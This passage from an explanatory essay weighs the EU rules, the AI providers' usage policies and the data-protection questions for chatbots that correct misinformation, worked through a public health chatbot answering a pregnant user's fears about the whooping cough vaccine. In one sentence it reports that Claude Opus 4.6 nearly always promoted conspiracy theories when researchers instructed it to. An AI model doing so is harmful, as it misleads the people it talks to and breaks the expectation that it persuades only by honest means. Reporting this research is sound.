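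EU rules on political advertising may also restrict corrections about elections. Since October 2025, they have banned online targeting that profiles people using special-category data, even with their consent. Whether a paid correction of an election rumour counts as political advertising depends on who publishes it and what it is meant to influence.

### What AI companies allow

An organisation that builds a chatbot on a commercial model must also follow the model provider's terms, which often change. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit manipulating or deceiving people, profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes, and using its models for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 has narrower political restrictions, which ban deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. It also requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are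 AI. Google's policy of December 2024 bans passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive.

Some companies also try to build such limits into the model. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should influence people only through legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. But Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted conspiracy theories when researchers instructed it to, so a published principle is weak evidence of how a model will behave.

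OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about how dangerous persuasion is. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to usage rules and monitoring. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list five months later.

### A health-service chatbot

Suppose a public health service in an EU country sets up a chatbot to correct myths about vaccines. One user, Ana, is pregnant and has read that the whooping cough vaccine causes stillbirths. The service could use several kinds of information to tailor its answer.

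| Information | Main legal issue | Should the chatbot use it? |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana types | Includes health data, so the service needs explicit consent or a basis in health law | Yes, to answer her question |
| Her medical record | The service collected it for her care and needs a legal basis for this new use | Only if she asks for something that depends on it |
| Her religion or politics, guessed from posts | Special-category data, which would realistically require explicit consent | No |
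| Her personality scores | Hard to show that a correction requires them | No |
| Her pulse, from a watch | Health data, and probably emotion recognition that the service must disclose | No |

Before she types anything, Ana should see that she is talking to an AI, that the health service runs it, and that its purpose is to correct false claims about vaccines. The AI Act requires only the first disclosure, and the GDPR requires the service to identify itself and explain why it is processing her data. Stating the purpose of correcting false claims goes further than these requirements, but the available evidence suggests that it would make the corrections only slightly less effective among people who stay. The notice should be part of the chatbot's opening message because users could easily miss a small label.

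If the service relies on consent, Ana has to be free to refuse without worrying that it will affect her care, because a public body has power over the people it serves. The simplest way to ensure this is to offer a good leaflet and a midwife's phone number on the same page. In the three-country HPV trial, government material did about as well as the chatbots, so she would lose little by choosing the leaflet.

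Ana then writes that her sister had a stillbirth two weeks after the vaccine. The chatbot should answer that point directly. It should explain that some stillbirths will follow a vaccination by chance, and describe how researchers compare rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated women. It should also mention the vaccine's known side effects, even though they don't help its case. The service doesn't need to keep the sister's history, which she never agreed to share. It could delete the transcript after a short period and keep only a sample with identifying details removed, so that outsiders can check the chatbot's accuracy.

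If Ana adds that she had a severe reaction to an earlier vaccine, she is asking for medical advice about her own case rather than about a myth. OpenAI's policies bar tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's call for a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reaches the public, which is hard to do in a live conversation. The service would have to limit the chatbot to general information that its doctors had approved and pass questions like Ana's to a midwife.

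The service might also want to reach people who never visit its website by having the chatbot reply to vaccine myths on social media. An account that was labelled as a chatbot and used only the post it was answering would avoid the deception and most of the profiling in the Zurich experiment. But Ana wouldn't have asked for the reply, and a public answer about her pregnancy could draw strangers' attention to her. If the account instead posted a link to the chatbot, without mentioning anything she had written, she could decide whether to use it.
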